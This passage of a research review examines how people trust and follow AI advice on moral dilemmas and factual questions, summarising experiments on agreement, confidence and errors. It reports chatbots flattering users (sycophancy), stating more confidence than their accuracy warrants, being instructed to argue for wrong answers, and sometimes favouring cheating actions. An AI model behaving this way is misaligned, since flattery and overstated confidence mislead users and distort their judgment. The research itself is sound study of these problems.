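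Comparing the advisers in pairs gives less support to the idea that people look for shared reasons. The two advisers that recommended the party differed only in their reasons, and their 2-point difference in score was not statistically significant. The first and third advisers both appealed to friendship and differed only in their decision, and the one that shared the participant's supposed decision scored 8 points lower.

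This odd result may arise because the researchers inferred participants' decisions from a questionnaire instead of asking what they would do. A person can value friendship above achievement but still stay at home to work. If the questionnaire predicted 60% of people's decisions correctly, and everyone ignored the reasons and picked an adviser who agreed with their decision, the people it predicted correctly would split evenly between the first two advisers, with 30% choosing each. The other 40% could only choose the third. These figures are almost identical to the actual results.

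The experiment therefore can't show that shared reasons mattered more than shared decisions, or even that reasons mattered at all. The researchers acknowledge that the questionnaire may not match the decisions people would make. They could settle this by first asking participants for their own decisions and adding a fourth adviser who recommends staying at home because the presentation matters for a career. If people choose an adviser by decision alone, the fourth adviser should take about half of the third adviser's 40% share. If they care about shared reasons, the third adviser should keep most of that share.

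Next, participants chose advisers for new tasks, such as responding to an apology or screening job candidates, without seeing what the advisers would say. Their preferences shifted by 13 points from the reasons-only adviser towards the one that shared both, although no adviser had a significant lead. The researchers suggest that people pay more attention to an adviser's decisions when it might act for them. But people who chose advisers only by whether they agreed with the decision would also produce a shift like this, because they could no longer see a decision.

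This time participants could also refuse all three advisers, and matching an adviser to their values was not always enough to make them use it. They refused all three in 12% of choices about whom to consult, 27% about who should draft a message and 38% about who should act on their behalf. The third of participants with the strongest preferences between the competing values refused help with drafting 41% of the time, compared with 16% for the third with the weakest.

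### Good judgment or a taste for agreement

Trusting an adviser who shares one's values can make sense for someone who thinks a moral question is subjective. They may want the answer that fits their own values, and such an adviser is more likely to find it, just as a friend with similar tastes is more likely to recommend a restaurant they like.

For someone who thinks the question has a correct answer, agreement is useful evidence only if their own judgment is better than chance and the adviser reached its verdict independently. Suppose the reader is right about 70% of yes-or-no questions and the adviser about 60%. When they agree, the probability that they are right is:

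(0.7 × 0.6) / (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4) = 0.78

If the adviser copies the reader, the two always agree, and the probability stays at 0.70. A reader who mistakes this for a second opinion becomes 8 points more confident than they should be.

Chatbots can behave like the copying adviser when they tell users what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. Everett and colleagues cite a preprint suggesting that sycophantic AI tools can worsen people's tendency to favour information that supports their beliefs. People also saw these tools as more intelligent and more moral. If people trust advisers more when they agree with them, developers have a reason to build advisers that agree. Myers and Everett also worry that developers could avoid utilitarian advice to win users' trust, even where that advice would be better.

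Participants in Myers and Everett's studies trusted advisers who agreed with them. They may have taken agreement as a sign of good judgment, or they may have liked hearing their own view. Most of the existing evidence fits both explanations, but the preference for a consistent adviser suggests that people care about more than hearing their own view. Wolff's dissertation also suggests this, since it reports that people often revised their first decision when an adviser opposed it, especially if they found the advice helpful.

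In a better test, researchers would tell some participants that the adviser had seen their verdict before replying, and others that it had not. Agreement is much weaker evidence when the adviser has seen the verdict. People who use agreement as evidence should therefore trust that adviser less, while people who simply enjoy agreement should trust both about equally.

Researchers could also put the same factual mistake, such as a false claim about inheritance law, into advice favoring each side of a family dispute. If the mistake lowers participants' trust only when they dislike the verdict, agreeing with the verdict is making them less careful.

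Either experiment should also ask participants whether they think the dilemma has a correct answer, because those who do have a reason to care whether the adviser reached its verdict independently. Participants who only want advice that fits their own values have less reason to mind if the adviser has seen their verdict, so if they trust both advisers equally, that would not clearly show that they like being flattered.

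## Following moral advice without trusting the adviser

People can follow an adviser they don't trust. In the 12-country study, participants trusted AI advisers less than human ones but still moved their judgments towards the AI's advice. Several other experiments have found a wide gap between how much people trust an adviser and how much they rely on the advice. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone should take a moral view on trust.

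### ChatGPT on both sides of the trolley problem

For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) first asked ChatGPT several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. They did this in December 2022, two weeks after the chatbot's release, and its answers were sometimes for the sacrifice and sometimes against it.

They then showed Americans one of two versions of the trolley problem, along with a screenshot of one of these answers. The switch version involves diverting the trolley towards one person, and the bridge version involves pushing a large stranger into its path. Both closely match the boxcar scenarios that Garcia and colleagues used. Some participants read that the answer came from ChatGPT, and others that it came from a moral advisor.

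Judgments tended to follow whichever advice participants had read, in both versions and with both labels. In the bridge version, advice could even reverse the majority's judgment. Yet 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgment without it. The judgments people said they would have made alone still leaned towards the advice they had read. Because the researchers had assigned the advice at random, those judgments should have been similar whichever advice people read.

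The researchers recruited 1,851 people but analysed only the 767 (41%) who could correctly say afterwards who had advised them and which side the advice took. They had planned this exclusion from the start, but it may exaggerate the advice's effect. Someone who opposed pushing the stranger might misremember advice to push him as advice against it, and excluding such people leaves a group whose judgments match the advice more often.

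There was also no group without advice. Ikeda (2024) added one in a study in Japan, *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*. In it, 111 people judged the dilemmas unaided and 1,814 others each received advice on one of four tasks. Advice changed judgments about the switch dilemma but made no significant difference on the bridge dilemma. Ikeda suggests that decisions rooted in negative emotions are harder to influence. People who trusted AI more were not more influenced by the advice. People who generally worry about making wrong decisions were more influenced, whether the advice came from ChatGPT or an expert.

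### The same advice from a philosopher and a chatbot

In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) used everyday conflicts between self-interest and helping others instead of trolley problems. In one dilemma, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to their uncle for $200, then finds they could get $300 for it online.

In the first study, 189 people in the United Kingdom read six such dilemmas, each with four sentences of advice written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Some participants always received advice favouring the selfish option, and others always received advice favouring the generous one. The researchers credited the advice either to ChatGPT or to Frederick Shields, supposedly a philosopher with a PhD. Participants then marked what should be done on a slider from −50 (selfish) to 50 (generous).

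People who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than people who read generous advice. The label did not significantly change this gap, although participants rated the philosopher more reliable (57.6 out of 100, compared with 51.1). They also rated him more trustworthy, but only when the advice was generous.

Landes and colleagues conclude that the two advisers were equally persuasive, but their sample of 189 people is too small to establish this. The estimated difference was 2 points, with a margin of error of about 11 points either way, almost as large as the effect of the advice itself. Other experiments make the conclusion more believable. Krügel and colleagues found that advice had a similar influence under both labels, and Wolff found no meaningful difference between AI and human advisers in four studies.

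### An adviser with a bad record

The second study, with 490 people, tested whether the quality of an adviser's past advice matters. Participants first judged either the laptop dilemma or one about a used car. They then tried out "AdviceAI", which they thought was an experimental system but was really GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed it to give very useful advice to some participants and useless advice to others. When one person asked how to deal with teammates who weren't doing their share, it recommended holding daily interpretive dance sessions and keeping at least three kinds of potted plant in the office.

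On a scale from −50 to 50, participants rated the quality of the good version's advice at 38 and the bad version's at −33. Both groups then saw the same prepared advice, either selfish or generous, about their original dilemma and judged the dilemma again. The table gives the fitted model's average shifts, with positive numbers meaning that answers became more generous.

| Earlier advice from AdviceAI | After generous advice | After selfish advice |
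|---|---|---|
| Good | +6.2 | −17.6 |
| Bad | +11.5 | −17.6 |

The bad record did not make the advice less persuasive. The gap between the effects of generous and selfish advice was 24 points for the version with a good record and 29 for the version with a bad one. After allowing for sampling error, a good record could have widened the gap by about 5 points at most, so this evidence is firmer than the first study's.

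Participants had noticed the bad version's faults. At the end, they still rated the good version as more trustworthy and said they would be more willing to follow its advice. But their rating of the bad version's quality had risen from −33 to about 1, presumably because its last piece of advice made sense. Participants also believed they were helping to test unfinished software, which they may have expected to answer some questions well and others very badly. They might have been less forgiving of a philosopher who gave equally absurd advice.

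### Good reasons, no reasons and absurd reasons

In the third study, 663 people used the good version of AdviceAI, and all received selfish advice on the dilemma they had already judged. This time the researchers varied the reasons given for the advice. For the laptop dilemma, one group read the advice from the earlier studies, which said that the extra $100 could pay for future upgrades and that the uncle would probably understand. A second group read a bare recommendation to sell for more money, followed by a neutral restatement of the dilemma to match the other advice in length. A third group read that laptops can become sentient and might feel underappreciated at $200, and that fortune-telling squirrels favoured the higher price.

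In the first two groups combined, the average answer fell from 25.3 to 16.9, a shift of about 8 points towards the selfish option. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. In the third group, answers moved against the advice and became 7 points more generous. Landes and colleagues had not predicted this result and recommend caution about it.

They infer that people decide separately for each answer whether to defer to the model. In their view, readers check a reply for obvious faults and, if they find none, move towards its recommendation because the model made it. The reasons need only seem good enough to avoid raising suspicion. Participants, however, mostly rejected the idea that AdviceAI's recommendation was in itself a reason to change their answer. They also said that the good reasons had made them rethink more than the bare recommendation had, though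 both moved their answers by a similar amount.

A larger experiment supports this account. In *Justification optional* (2026), the three researchers who ran the 2023 trolley study gave 1,269 people advice on a sacrificial dilemma, with or without an ethical justification. Participants accepted the advice as readily without a justification as with one, whether it was attributed to ChatGPT or to a moral advisor. The researchers suggest that advice may offer people an easy way out of a dilemma.

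### Whether people are really deferring

The third study is weaker evidence for deference than it first appears. The published averages imply a shift of about 10 points with good reasons and 7 with none, a difference of about 3. But they are also compatible with a difference of as much as 7 points, in which case adding good reasons would double the effect of the recommendation alone.

The bare recommendation also contained an obvious reason to follow it. AdviceAI told participants to choose the option "where you sell the laptop for more money", and the restatement ended with the $300 offer. Some participants may have changed their minds because they reconsidered the money, not because they deferred to AdviceAI.

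Two groups can also change their answers by the same amount for different reasons. People who read good reasons may have found them convincing, while people who read none may have deferred to the model. The averages would look the same if everyone had deferred. The study had no group that answered twice without advice, so it can't separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of being asked again. Repetition is unlikely to explain everything, though, because selfish and generous advice moved people in opposite directions in the second study.

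Researchers could test for deference by telling some participants beforehand that a coin toss had decided which option AdviceAI recommended. A recommendation without reasons would then give them no evidence about what to do. If it still moved their answers by 7 points, they would be responding to the suggestion itself rather than deferring to AdviceAI.

One experiment did find that reasons mattered. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) studied 165 people at a laboratory owned by the Russian bank Sberbank. Some heard six actors give the same unpopular answers to moral dilemmas. Others heard these answers from a supposed AI, which was actually a set of recordings in a robotic voice. For some of these listeners, the AI justified its answers in a sentence or two, and for the rest it gave no reasons. The researchers report that the AI influenced people much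 more when it gave reasons, and that it then influenced them about as much as the actors did.

Their scoring makes this result hard to rely on. They measured how far each person's answers were from predicted answers, and treated a smaller distance as more conformity. But they also write that the predicted answers came from the control group, which had no adviser. If so, a smaller distance would mean less influence. The interviews do fit their interpretation. People who heard bare verdicts tended to call the AI soulless or badly trained, while some who heard reasons thought it knew a lot about ethics.

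If the result is right, it may differ from the others because the AI was defending answers that most people considered wrong. Without a reason, such an answer looks like a malfunction, and a reason gives people some cause to take it seriously. Advice to sell a laptop to the highest bidder looks sensible enough without a reason. Reasons may therefore matter more when an adviser takes the unpopular side of a clear question than when it takes either side of a contested one. Researchers could test this by comparing advice with and without reasons on both kinds of question.

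### When money is at stake

In all these experiments, participants could change their answers at no cost. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* reports an experiment in which participants had money to lose. They entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of it they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Before deciding, some discussed it in a live text chat with ChatGPT, some did so with another participant, and the rest had no discussion. The researchers truthfully told those who had an adviser whether it was a person or an AI.

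| Outcome | ChatGPT | Another participant | No adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the adviser (out of 7) | 5.64 | 4.35 | – |
| How convincing the advice was | 5.01 | 3.45 | – |
| Average donation | £25.80 | £28.30 | £30.40 |
| Confidence in the decision | 82.7 | 83.4 | 78.7 |

People strongly preferred the AI's advice, but neither their donations nor their confidence in their decisions differed significantly between groups. Few studies of moral advice measure confidence directly. This one did, but only for participants' own decisions, so it doesn't show how sure they were that the adviser was right.

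The preference for AI is compatible with the lower trust in AI advisers that other studies found. Here the human answers came from anonymous strangers. They averaged 65 words, compared with ChatGPT's 525, and were less likely to offer facts or explain a recommendation. Landes and colleagues instead compared ChatGPT with a supposed philosopher credited with the same text.

The data are less conclusive than the title's further claim that neither kind of advice "changes incentivised behaviour". People who talked to ChatGPT gave £4.60 less on average than people with no adviser. Given the margin of error, the true effect could be anything from a £10 drop to a £1 rise.

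An average can also stay the same while individuals change their minds. If one person planned to give £20 and another £40, and both settled on £30 after talking to ChatGPT, each would have moved by £10 but their average would still be £30. Landes and colleagues avoided this problem by giving everyone in a group advice in the same direction. In the donation experiment, advisers could recommend any amount or none.

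ChatGPT affirmed people's existing plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. When the researchers asked it directly how to divide the money, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts, but the amounts it suggested in conversation averaged about £37, compared with £36 for human advisers. People's initial plans accounted for about 69% of the variation in their final donations, which is unsurprising if advisers seldom challenged those plans.

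### What trust ratings miss

In both the experiments with everyday dilemmas and those with donations, which used different methods, changing the adviser changed how much people trusted it but had no detectable effect on what they decided.

| Advisers compared | More trusted | Measure of influence | Difference in influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A philosopher and an AI with the same advice | The philosopher, for generous advice | Position of a slider after reading | Not significant |
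| An AI with a good record and one with a bad record | The AI with the good record | Movement of a slider after reading | Not significant |
| A stranger and an AI in live chat | The AI | Money promised to charity | Not significant |

One likely reason is that a trust rating covers an adviser's conduct in general, whereas a participant deciding about the laptop is judging a specific reply. A person who thinks chatbots are often wrong can still find nothing wrong with that reply. A person can also trust an adviser completely and not change their mind, if the adviser already agreed with them.

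The measures also differ in how easily they change. A slider can record a slight change of mind, such as a shift from 25 to 17 by someone who still favours selling to the uncle, while a yes-or-no verdict on the trolley problem changes only if someone switches sides. With a donation, switching sides also affects how much money someone keeps, so their choice may reflect how much they need the money as well as what they think is right.

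Trust ratings are therefore a poor guide to how much a chatbot influences people. But a shift of 8 points on a 100-point slider doesn't show that people let a chatbot make their moral judgments for them. Landes and colleagues describe the persuasion they found as "far from overriding", and they didn't test whether it lasted.

### Why moral deference seems worse

Philosophers use "moral deference" to mean adopting a moral view because an adviser holds it, without being persuaded by the reasons for it. Most people believe what physicists say about the states of matter without checking it, but it seems odder to believe that eating meat is wrong solely because a friend, a priest or a professor said so. Even slight moral deference worries Landes and colleagues, because they think people should work on their own moral judgment.

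Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagined an app that answers any moral question and is known to be reliable. Howell thinks there would be something wrong with relying on it, even if morality is objective and the app is right. The objection is to deference, and someone who asks for advice is no longer deferring once they see the reason behind it and believe it for that reason.

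Howell uses a case of amnesia to argue that doubts about the adviser can't fully explain why it seems strange to defer on moral questions, even though people disagree so much about ethics that moral experts are hard to identify. A man who has forgotten his wife's name should accept evidence of what he used to think it was. But if he has forgotten his moral views and discovers that he used to believe abortion was wrong, it seems strange for him simply to readopt that belief, though he has no special reason to distrust his former self.

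*Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) surveys several others, including the possibility that people should use their own moral understanding. As Howell describes Hills's account, someone who understands why an act is wrong can explain it in their own words and apply the explanation to similar cases. A person who learns from an app that hurting animals is wrong may know that it is wrong but be unable to explain why or apply the reason to similar cases. If the app told the laptop's owner to keep the promise, the owner might still not know what to do about a promised bicycle.

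This also suggests a better experiment on AI advice. After people read advice about the laptop, researchers could change a morally important detail, such as whether the owner had promised the laptop to the uncle or only mentioned a price. People who had understood the reasons should adjust their answers, while those who had only adopted the recommendation would have less basis for deciding how to adjust theirs.

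Howell doubts that a lack of understanding fully explains what is wrong with deferring to moral advice. He imagines Sam, who can explain and defend both utilitarianism and its rivals perfectly but asks the app which is true. Sam understands the answer once he has it, yet something still seems to be missing. Ursula can't explain her moral views well, but she reliably does the right thing and has appropriate feelings about it. She seems admirable despite lacking the kind of understanding Hills describes.

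Howell's own explanation is that a belief held out of deference is disconnected from the rest of a person's moral character. A generous person notices when others need help, wants to give it and feels good about doing so. Someone who gives money because an app recommends it may do just as much good without having any of these traits. The app's advice might help a person develop the traits, as parents' instructions do for children, but it might also let the person do without them.

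### Deferring on clear questions

Howell thinks moral deference is "if anything worse" when everyone agrees, which suggests that disagreement is not what makes it suspect. Almost everyone knows that torturing people for fun is wrong, and an adult who had to look this up would be more worrying than one who looked up the ethics of eating meat.

Someone who defers to an adviser on a clear moral question will very likely get the answer that nearly everyone accepts, but needing to ask reflects badly on them. Being unsure about a contested question such as assisted death doesn't reflect badly on anyone, but it is much harder to tell whether the adviser is any good.

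Clear questions might help with that difficulty because, as Howell points out, people can check an adviser's answers to questions they can answer themselves, then rely on the adviser for others. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* uses the wrongness of torturing babies for fun to argue that anyone who believes in moral facts should accept that there could be moral experts. But getting easy questions right is weak evidence of skill at hard ones, because a poor judge would also get the easy ones right.

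### Deferring to a more reliable judge

The philosophy blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013) grants that understanding is valuable and that relying on someone's word doesn't provide it. But it argues that this makes deference less than ideal at most, and gives nobody a reason to ignore reliable advice. Ignoring the advice doesn't provide understanding either, and may leave a person with a worse answer.

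Enoch (2014), in *A Defense Of Moral Deference*, goes further and argues that refusing to defer can be wrong. If someone gets a certain kind of moral question right 70% of the time and knows that a friend gets it right 85% of the time, following their own judgment instead of the friend's doubles their chance of error, from 15% to 30%. When the decision affects other people, they bear the extra risk. It would be self-indulgent to risk harming somebody to exercise one's own moral understanding.

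Howell can accept most of this. He agrees that people should often defer when they would otherwise run a serious risk of acting wrongly, and he finds fault with the person rather than the act. The remaining disagreement is about how much that fault matters. A doctor who follows an ethics committee's better judgment treats the patient well, but if she never learns to see what the committee saw, she will need its help again next time and may not realise when to ask.

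Enoch's argument depends on having good reason to think the adviser is more reliable. In the second study by Landes and colleagues, participants first saw one version of AdviceAI recommend potted plants as a solution to an unfair workload, yet its later advice influenced them as much as the good version's did. If they were deferring, they were not doing it for the reason Enoch gives. They could reply that the later advice looked sensible, but then they would be relying on their own judgment, which deferring to a better judge was supposed to improve on.

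The argument also assumes that there is a correct answer for the adviser to give reliably. Someone who thinks a moral question is subjective can still defer in a more limited way, by asking an adviser to work out what their own values imply. In Howell's example, honesty and respect for parents conflict, and a person asks a priest who shares their values whether to lie to their parents about how well the parents raised them. Howell finds this less troubling than taking the values themselves from the priest. Such deference requires an adviser who knows what the person cares about, but AdviceAI gave the same prepared advice about the laptop to people who valued family loyalty and to people who needed the $100.

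## Confidence in answers that can be checked

Enoch's argument for deferring to a more reliable judge depends on people being able to tell how reliable a judge is. Researchers can test this ability with trivia and physics questions, which have answer keys that moral questions lack. They can compare people's confidence in a model's answers with how often the answers are right.

### Judging an answer by its explanation

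In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people in the United States to judge language models' answers. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

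The researchers also extracted the probability the model assigned to its own answer, a number chatbots don't normally display. They treated this probability as the model's confidence and compared both it and the participants' confidence with the correct answers.

Their first measure was calibration error. They sorted answers into bands by confidence and calculated:

calibration error = Σ (share of answers in the band) × |average confidence − share correct|

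Suppose a reader is 90% sure of 30 answers, 21 of which are right, and 50% sure of another 10, five of which are right. Confidence differs from accuracy by 0.20 in the first group and 0 in the second, so the error is 0.75 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0, or 0.15. In the experiments with GPT-3.5, participants' error was about 0.29. On the exam questions, this was mainly because participants overestimated how often the models were right.

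The second measure was how often participants were more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. Participants scored 59% or 60% with each model, while the models' own probabilities scored between 75% and 78%. The models' explanations therefore gave participants little of the information that distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

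The low scores on this measure are stronger evidence than the overconfidence. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. Someone with a sensible view of a chatbot's usual, better performance would have overestimated it here. But this wouldn't explain why participants could barely tell right answers from wrong ones.

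### Longer explanations and hedged wording

In a second experiment with 179 people, the researchers prompted the models to write that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure of an answer. They also varied the length of the answers. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. A third version gave no reasons and was about nine words long.

People were appropriately less confident in answers that came with "I am not sure". But they were more confident in answers with longer explanations, even though the answers were the same at every length. They scored 54% at telling right answers from wrong ones with long explanations and 57% with no reasons, so the extra text did not help them spot errors. People may have been responding to the additional reasons in longer explanations rather than to the length, but those reasons did not help them judge the answers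 either.

Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. They kept only the ratings where it happened to match, such as when "I am not sure" accompanied an answer to which the model had assigned a low probability. In this subset, people's confidence was closer to the models' accuracy, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

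Hedging at random would also have reduced overconfidence, by making people less sure of every answer, but it would not have helped them tell good answers from bad. Their improvement at telling good answers from bad is therefore better evidence that matching a chatbot's wording to its confidence works. However, nobody in the experiment used a chatbot whose wording consistently matched its confidence. People who did might learn to rely on the wording more, or they might tire of the hedges and skip them.

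Matching the wording did not make participants' own answers to the exam questions more accurate. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

The researchers produced the hedges by changing the prompts. According to Steyvers, developers could also train models to give explanations that help users gauge uncertainty (UC Irvine, 2025). Those explanations would help only if the model's confidence were a good guide to its accuracy. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' stated confidence still exceeds their accuracy on average. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of 15 models on 200 questions, the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better calibrated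 than older ones.

### Showing people the model's confidence

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, tested how seeing an overconfident model's answers affects people. They combined facts from the database Wikidata into yes-or-no questions that were unlikely to be in models' training data. Each participant answered ten questions and estimated how likely they were to be right. The payment scheme rewarded honest estimates.

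Some participants then saw an answer from GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1, others also saw the model's stated confidence, and a control group saw nothing new. All participants could then revise each of their answers and their confidence in it. The analysis covered 1,161 people.

| What people saw | Accuracy before and after | Confidence before and after | Overconfidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 64.8% → 65.2% | 68.1% → 69.2% | 4.0 points |
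| The model's answer | 63.0% → 69.0% | 66.7% → 77.7% | 8.7 points |
| The answer and its stated confidence | 62.4% → 69.9% | 68.5% → 84.5% | 14.6 points |

People who saw the models' answers became more accurate, which justified some increase in confidence, but their confidence rose about twice as much as their accuracy. Showing them the model's stated confidence as well raised overconfidence further (p = .011) without a significant gain in accuracy.

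This is probably because the stated figures were far too high. On the experiment's pool of questions, GPT-4o averaged 94% confidence and 68% accuracy, and o1 averaged 96% and 81%. Steyvers and colleagues matched the wording to internal probabilities that tracked accuracy fairly well, whereas Sun and colleagues showed people whatever figure the model stated. Telling readers how confident a model is can therefore improve or worsen their judgment, depending on where the confidence estimate comes from.

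Overconfidence grew most when both the person and the model were relatively unsure. On those questions, the models were right 50% of the time, no better than chance, and people were right 54% of the time before they saw the models' answers. Seeing the answers did not make people more accurate, but it raised their overconfidence by about 19 points, or 23 points when the models' confidence was shown too.

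People also disagree about what a confidence figure means. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. Showing uncertainty in finer detail is not always better. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking uncertainty for individual words or word fragments made people agree with an AI more but did not help them detect its errors.

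In another experiment by Warren and colleagues, 5,151 people rated chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine. Confidence labels and lists of sources slightly affected what people thought of an answer, but these effects disappeared once people learned whether it was correct.

### An assistant that is always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether learning that answers were wrong makes people more careful with the next one. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic, probability and general knowledge, such as whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if shrunk to that size. The questions were hard, and people in a trial run got only 47% right.

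Participants then discussed five of the questions with an assistant and answered each one again. The assistant was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments, and the researchers told it which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The experiments mainly measured how often participants then adopted its answer, which is reliance rather than trust, but participants also rated the assistant at the end.

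The 123 students in the first experiment learned the correct answer after each conversation, while the 128 in the second did not. The last two columns of the table show students' ratings, from 1 to 7, of how likely they would be to follow the assistant's advice in a real situation and how often they thought it had said something wrong.

| Feedback | First four answers | Adopted its fifth answer | Would follow its advice | Said wrong things |
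|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | All right | 95% | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| Yes | Half right | 80% | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| Yes | All wrong | 61% | 2.5 | 5.6 |
| No | All right | 90% | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| No | Half right | 88% | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| No | All wrong | 89% | 3.9 | 4.0 |

Without feedback, an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had been right four times. With feedback, people relied on it less, but 61% still adopted its fifth answer. Each participant had been very unsure about their fifth question, so the researchers estimated that people would switch about 40% of the time by chance. The assistant was also right on about half of these questions, so following it was not always a mistake.

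The rise in people's confidence is harder to excuse. In the first experiment, average confidence on the fifth question rose from 21% to 76%, while accuracy went from 51% to 47%. If people had been good at telling when the assistant was right, they would have followed it mainly in those cases and become more accurate.

The third experiment, with 420 students, used a question that each person had answered correctly with very high confidence (95% on average). The assistant always argued for the wrong answer. When people received feedback, the assistant persuaded 67% of them if its earlier answers had all been right and 21% if they had all been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

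Feedback therefore protected people from the bad assistant but made them more vulnerable to a single error by the good one. Their trust in the good assistant may have been reasonable, because it had just corrected mistakes they had made confidently, and they had no way of knowing that the researchers had told it to lie on the last question.

The third experiment also compared conversations to one-line messages that only stated an answer. On average across all conditions, conversations persuaded 42% of people and the messages persuaded 17%. This suggests that an assistant's arguments make its verdict much more persuasive, even when the verdict is wrong.

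In the fourth experiment, adults recruited online talked to either GPT-5 or another participant, always with feedback. GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people on the final question after a perfect record and 55% after a mixed one. Human advisers persuaded 51% and 45%, not a significant difference. In the exit ratings, people's willingness to follow GPT-5's advice averaged 5.4 after a perfect record and 4.0 after a mixed one, compared with 4.3 and 3.8 for human advisers. Jones and colleagues suggest that the human advisers explained even correct answers badly, and so got less credit for them.

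### Noticing errors without learning from them

People without feedback caught some of the errors. In the first four conversations of the second experiment, the assistant persuaded 83% of those who disagreed with it when it was always right, and 53% when it was always wrong. In the exit ratings, they also thought the always-wrong assistant had made more errors than the always-right one. Yet they relied on both equally in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were sure enough of their own answers to keep them, but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

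People also could not tell why the assistant was wrong. After it made four errors and they received feedback on each, they thought it about equally likely that the assistant had made mistakes (5.7 out of 7) and that someone had instructed it to argue for wrong answers (5.9).

People often don't change their opinion of an AI even when they regularly learn whether its answers were right. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people learned after each of 30 tasks whether an AI had been right, and then estimated its future accuracy. In 67% of cases, the estimate did not change. Some of this may be rounding, since a person who expects an AI to be right 80% of the time has little reason to change that estimate after one more correct answer. People were more likely to change their estimate when the result was further from what they had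 expected.

*The Decision to Verify* (2026) studied people using a chatbot to search for information. When the chatbot gave a wrong answer, those who trusted it more were less likely to reach the right one.

### Without an answer key

None of these studies asked moral questions, so applying their findings to moral advice is an inference. Longer explanations made people more confident in answers that anyone could have looked up, and an assistant that argued its case persuaded more people than an answer alone did. Long, fluent moral advice may also raise confidence, although none of the experiments varied fluency separately. If so, readers would have less feedback to lower their confidence when the moral question is contested.

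A lawyer can correct a chatbot that misstates the law on assisted death, but no later event will prove that its answer gave too little weight to a dying friend's suffering. The family's anger would show only that they disagree. When a moral question is clear, though, readers notice a wrong answer at once, such as one that says it is fine to rob a bank to pay for a holiday.

Jones and colleagues similarly say that people may never get feedback on interpersonal or political matters. But they are unsure whether their results extend to ethics, where people often hold strong views that are part of their identity. In all four experiments, people were harder to persuade when they had been more confident in their own answer. Someone with a settled view on assisted death may therefore resist a chatbot's arguments more than someone who asks because they are undecided.

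The remedies may not carry over to subjective questions either. *Trust Me on This* (2026) found that naming sources raised trust in answers to factual and technical questions, but that people largely ignored the sources on subjective ones. Matching a model's wording to its confidence is even harder to carry over, because Steyvers and colleagues needed known correct answers to show that it helped.

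## How well models answer clear and contested moral questions

Whether readers are too confident in a model's moral answers depends on how good those answers are. On clear questions, researchers can compare a model's verdicts with most people's. On contested questions, they have used other measures, such as whether a model gives the same verdict twice and whether it notices the relevant facts.

### Certainty and consistency in 2023

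*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) introduced MoralChoice, a question set of 687 clear scenarios and 680 contested ones, each with two possible actions. In one clear scenario, a driver can wait for a pedestrian or run them over. In a contested one, a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks her child to help her end her life.

GPT-4 drafted the clear scenarios, and the researchers kept those where at least two of three annotators thought one action was clearly better. They wrote 100 contested scenarios by hand, had an older OpenAI model generate more like them, and reviewed the results themselves. The contested scenarios are dilemmas that seemed hard to the researchers, who did not poll people to check whether they disagreed about them.

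They put each scenario to 28 models in six ways, using three wordings and listing the two actions in either order. They sampled each model's answer several times per version and calculated the entropy of the answers, with p now standing for the share of a model's answers that favoured an action. Their measure of consistency is equivalent to:

consistency = 1 − (entropy of all answers pooled − average entropy within each version)

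Suppose one model always picks whichever action comes first, and another picks at random. Both choose each action half the time overall, so their pooled entropy is 1 bit. The first model is certain within each version of the question, so its entropy there is 0, but it scores 0 for consistency because its choice changes with the order of the actions. The second model's entropy is 1 bit within each version, and it scores 1 for consistency because it is equally uncertain every time.

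Most models chose the commonsense action in clear scenarios and were uncertain in contested ones. The exceptions in clear scenarios were mainly very small models, but at least seven of the 28 models tested strongly preferred taking a shortcut in a marathon or dealing themselves cards from the bottom of the deck.

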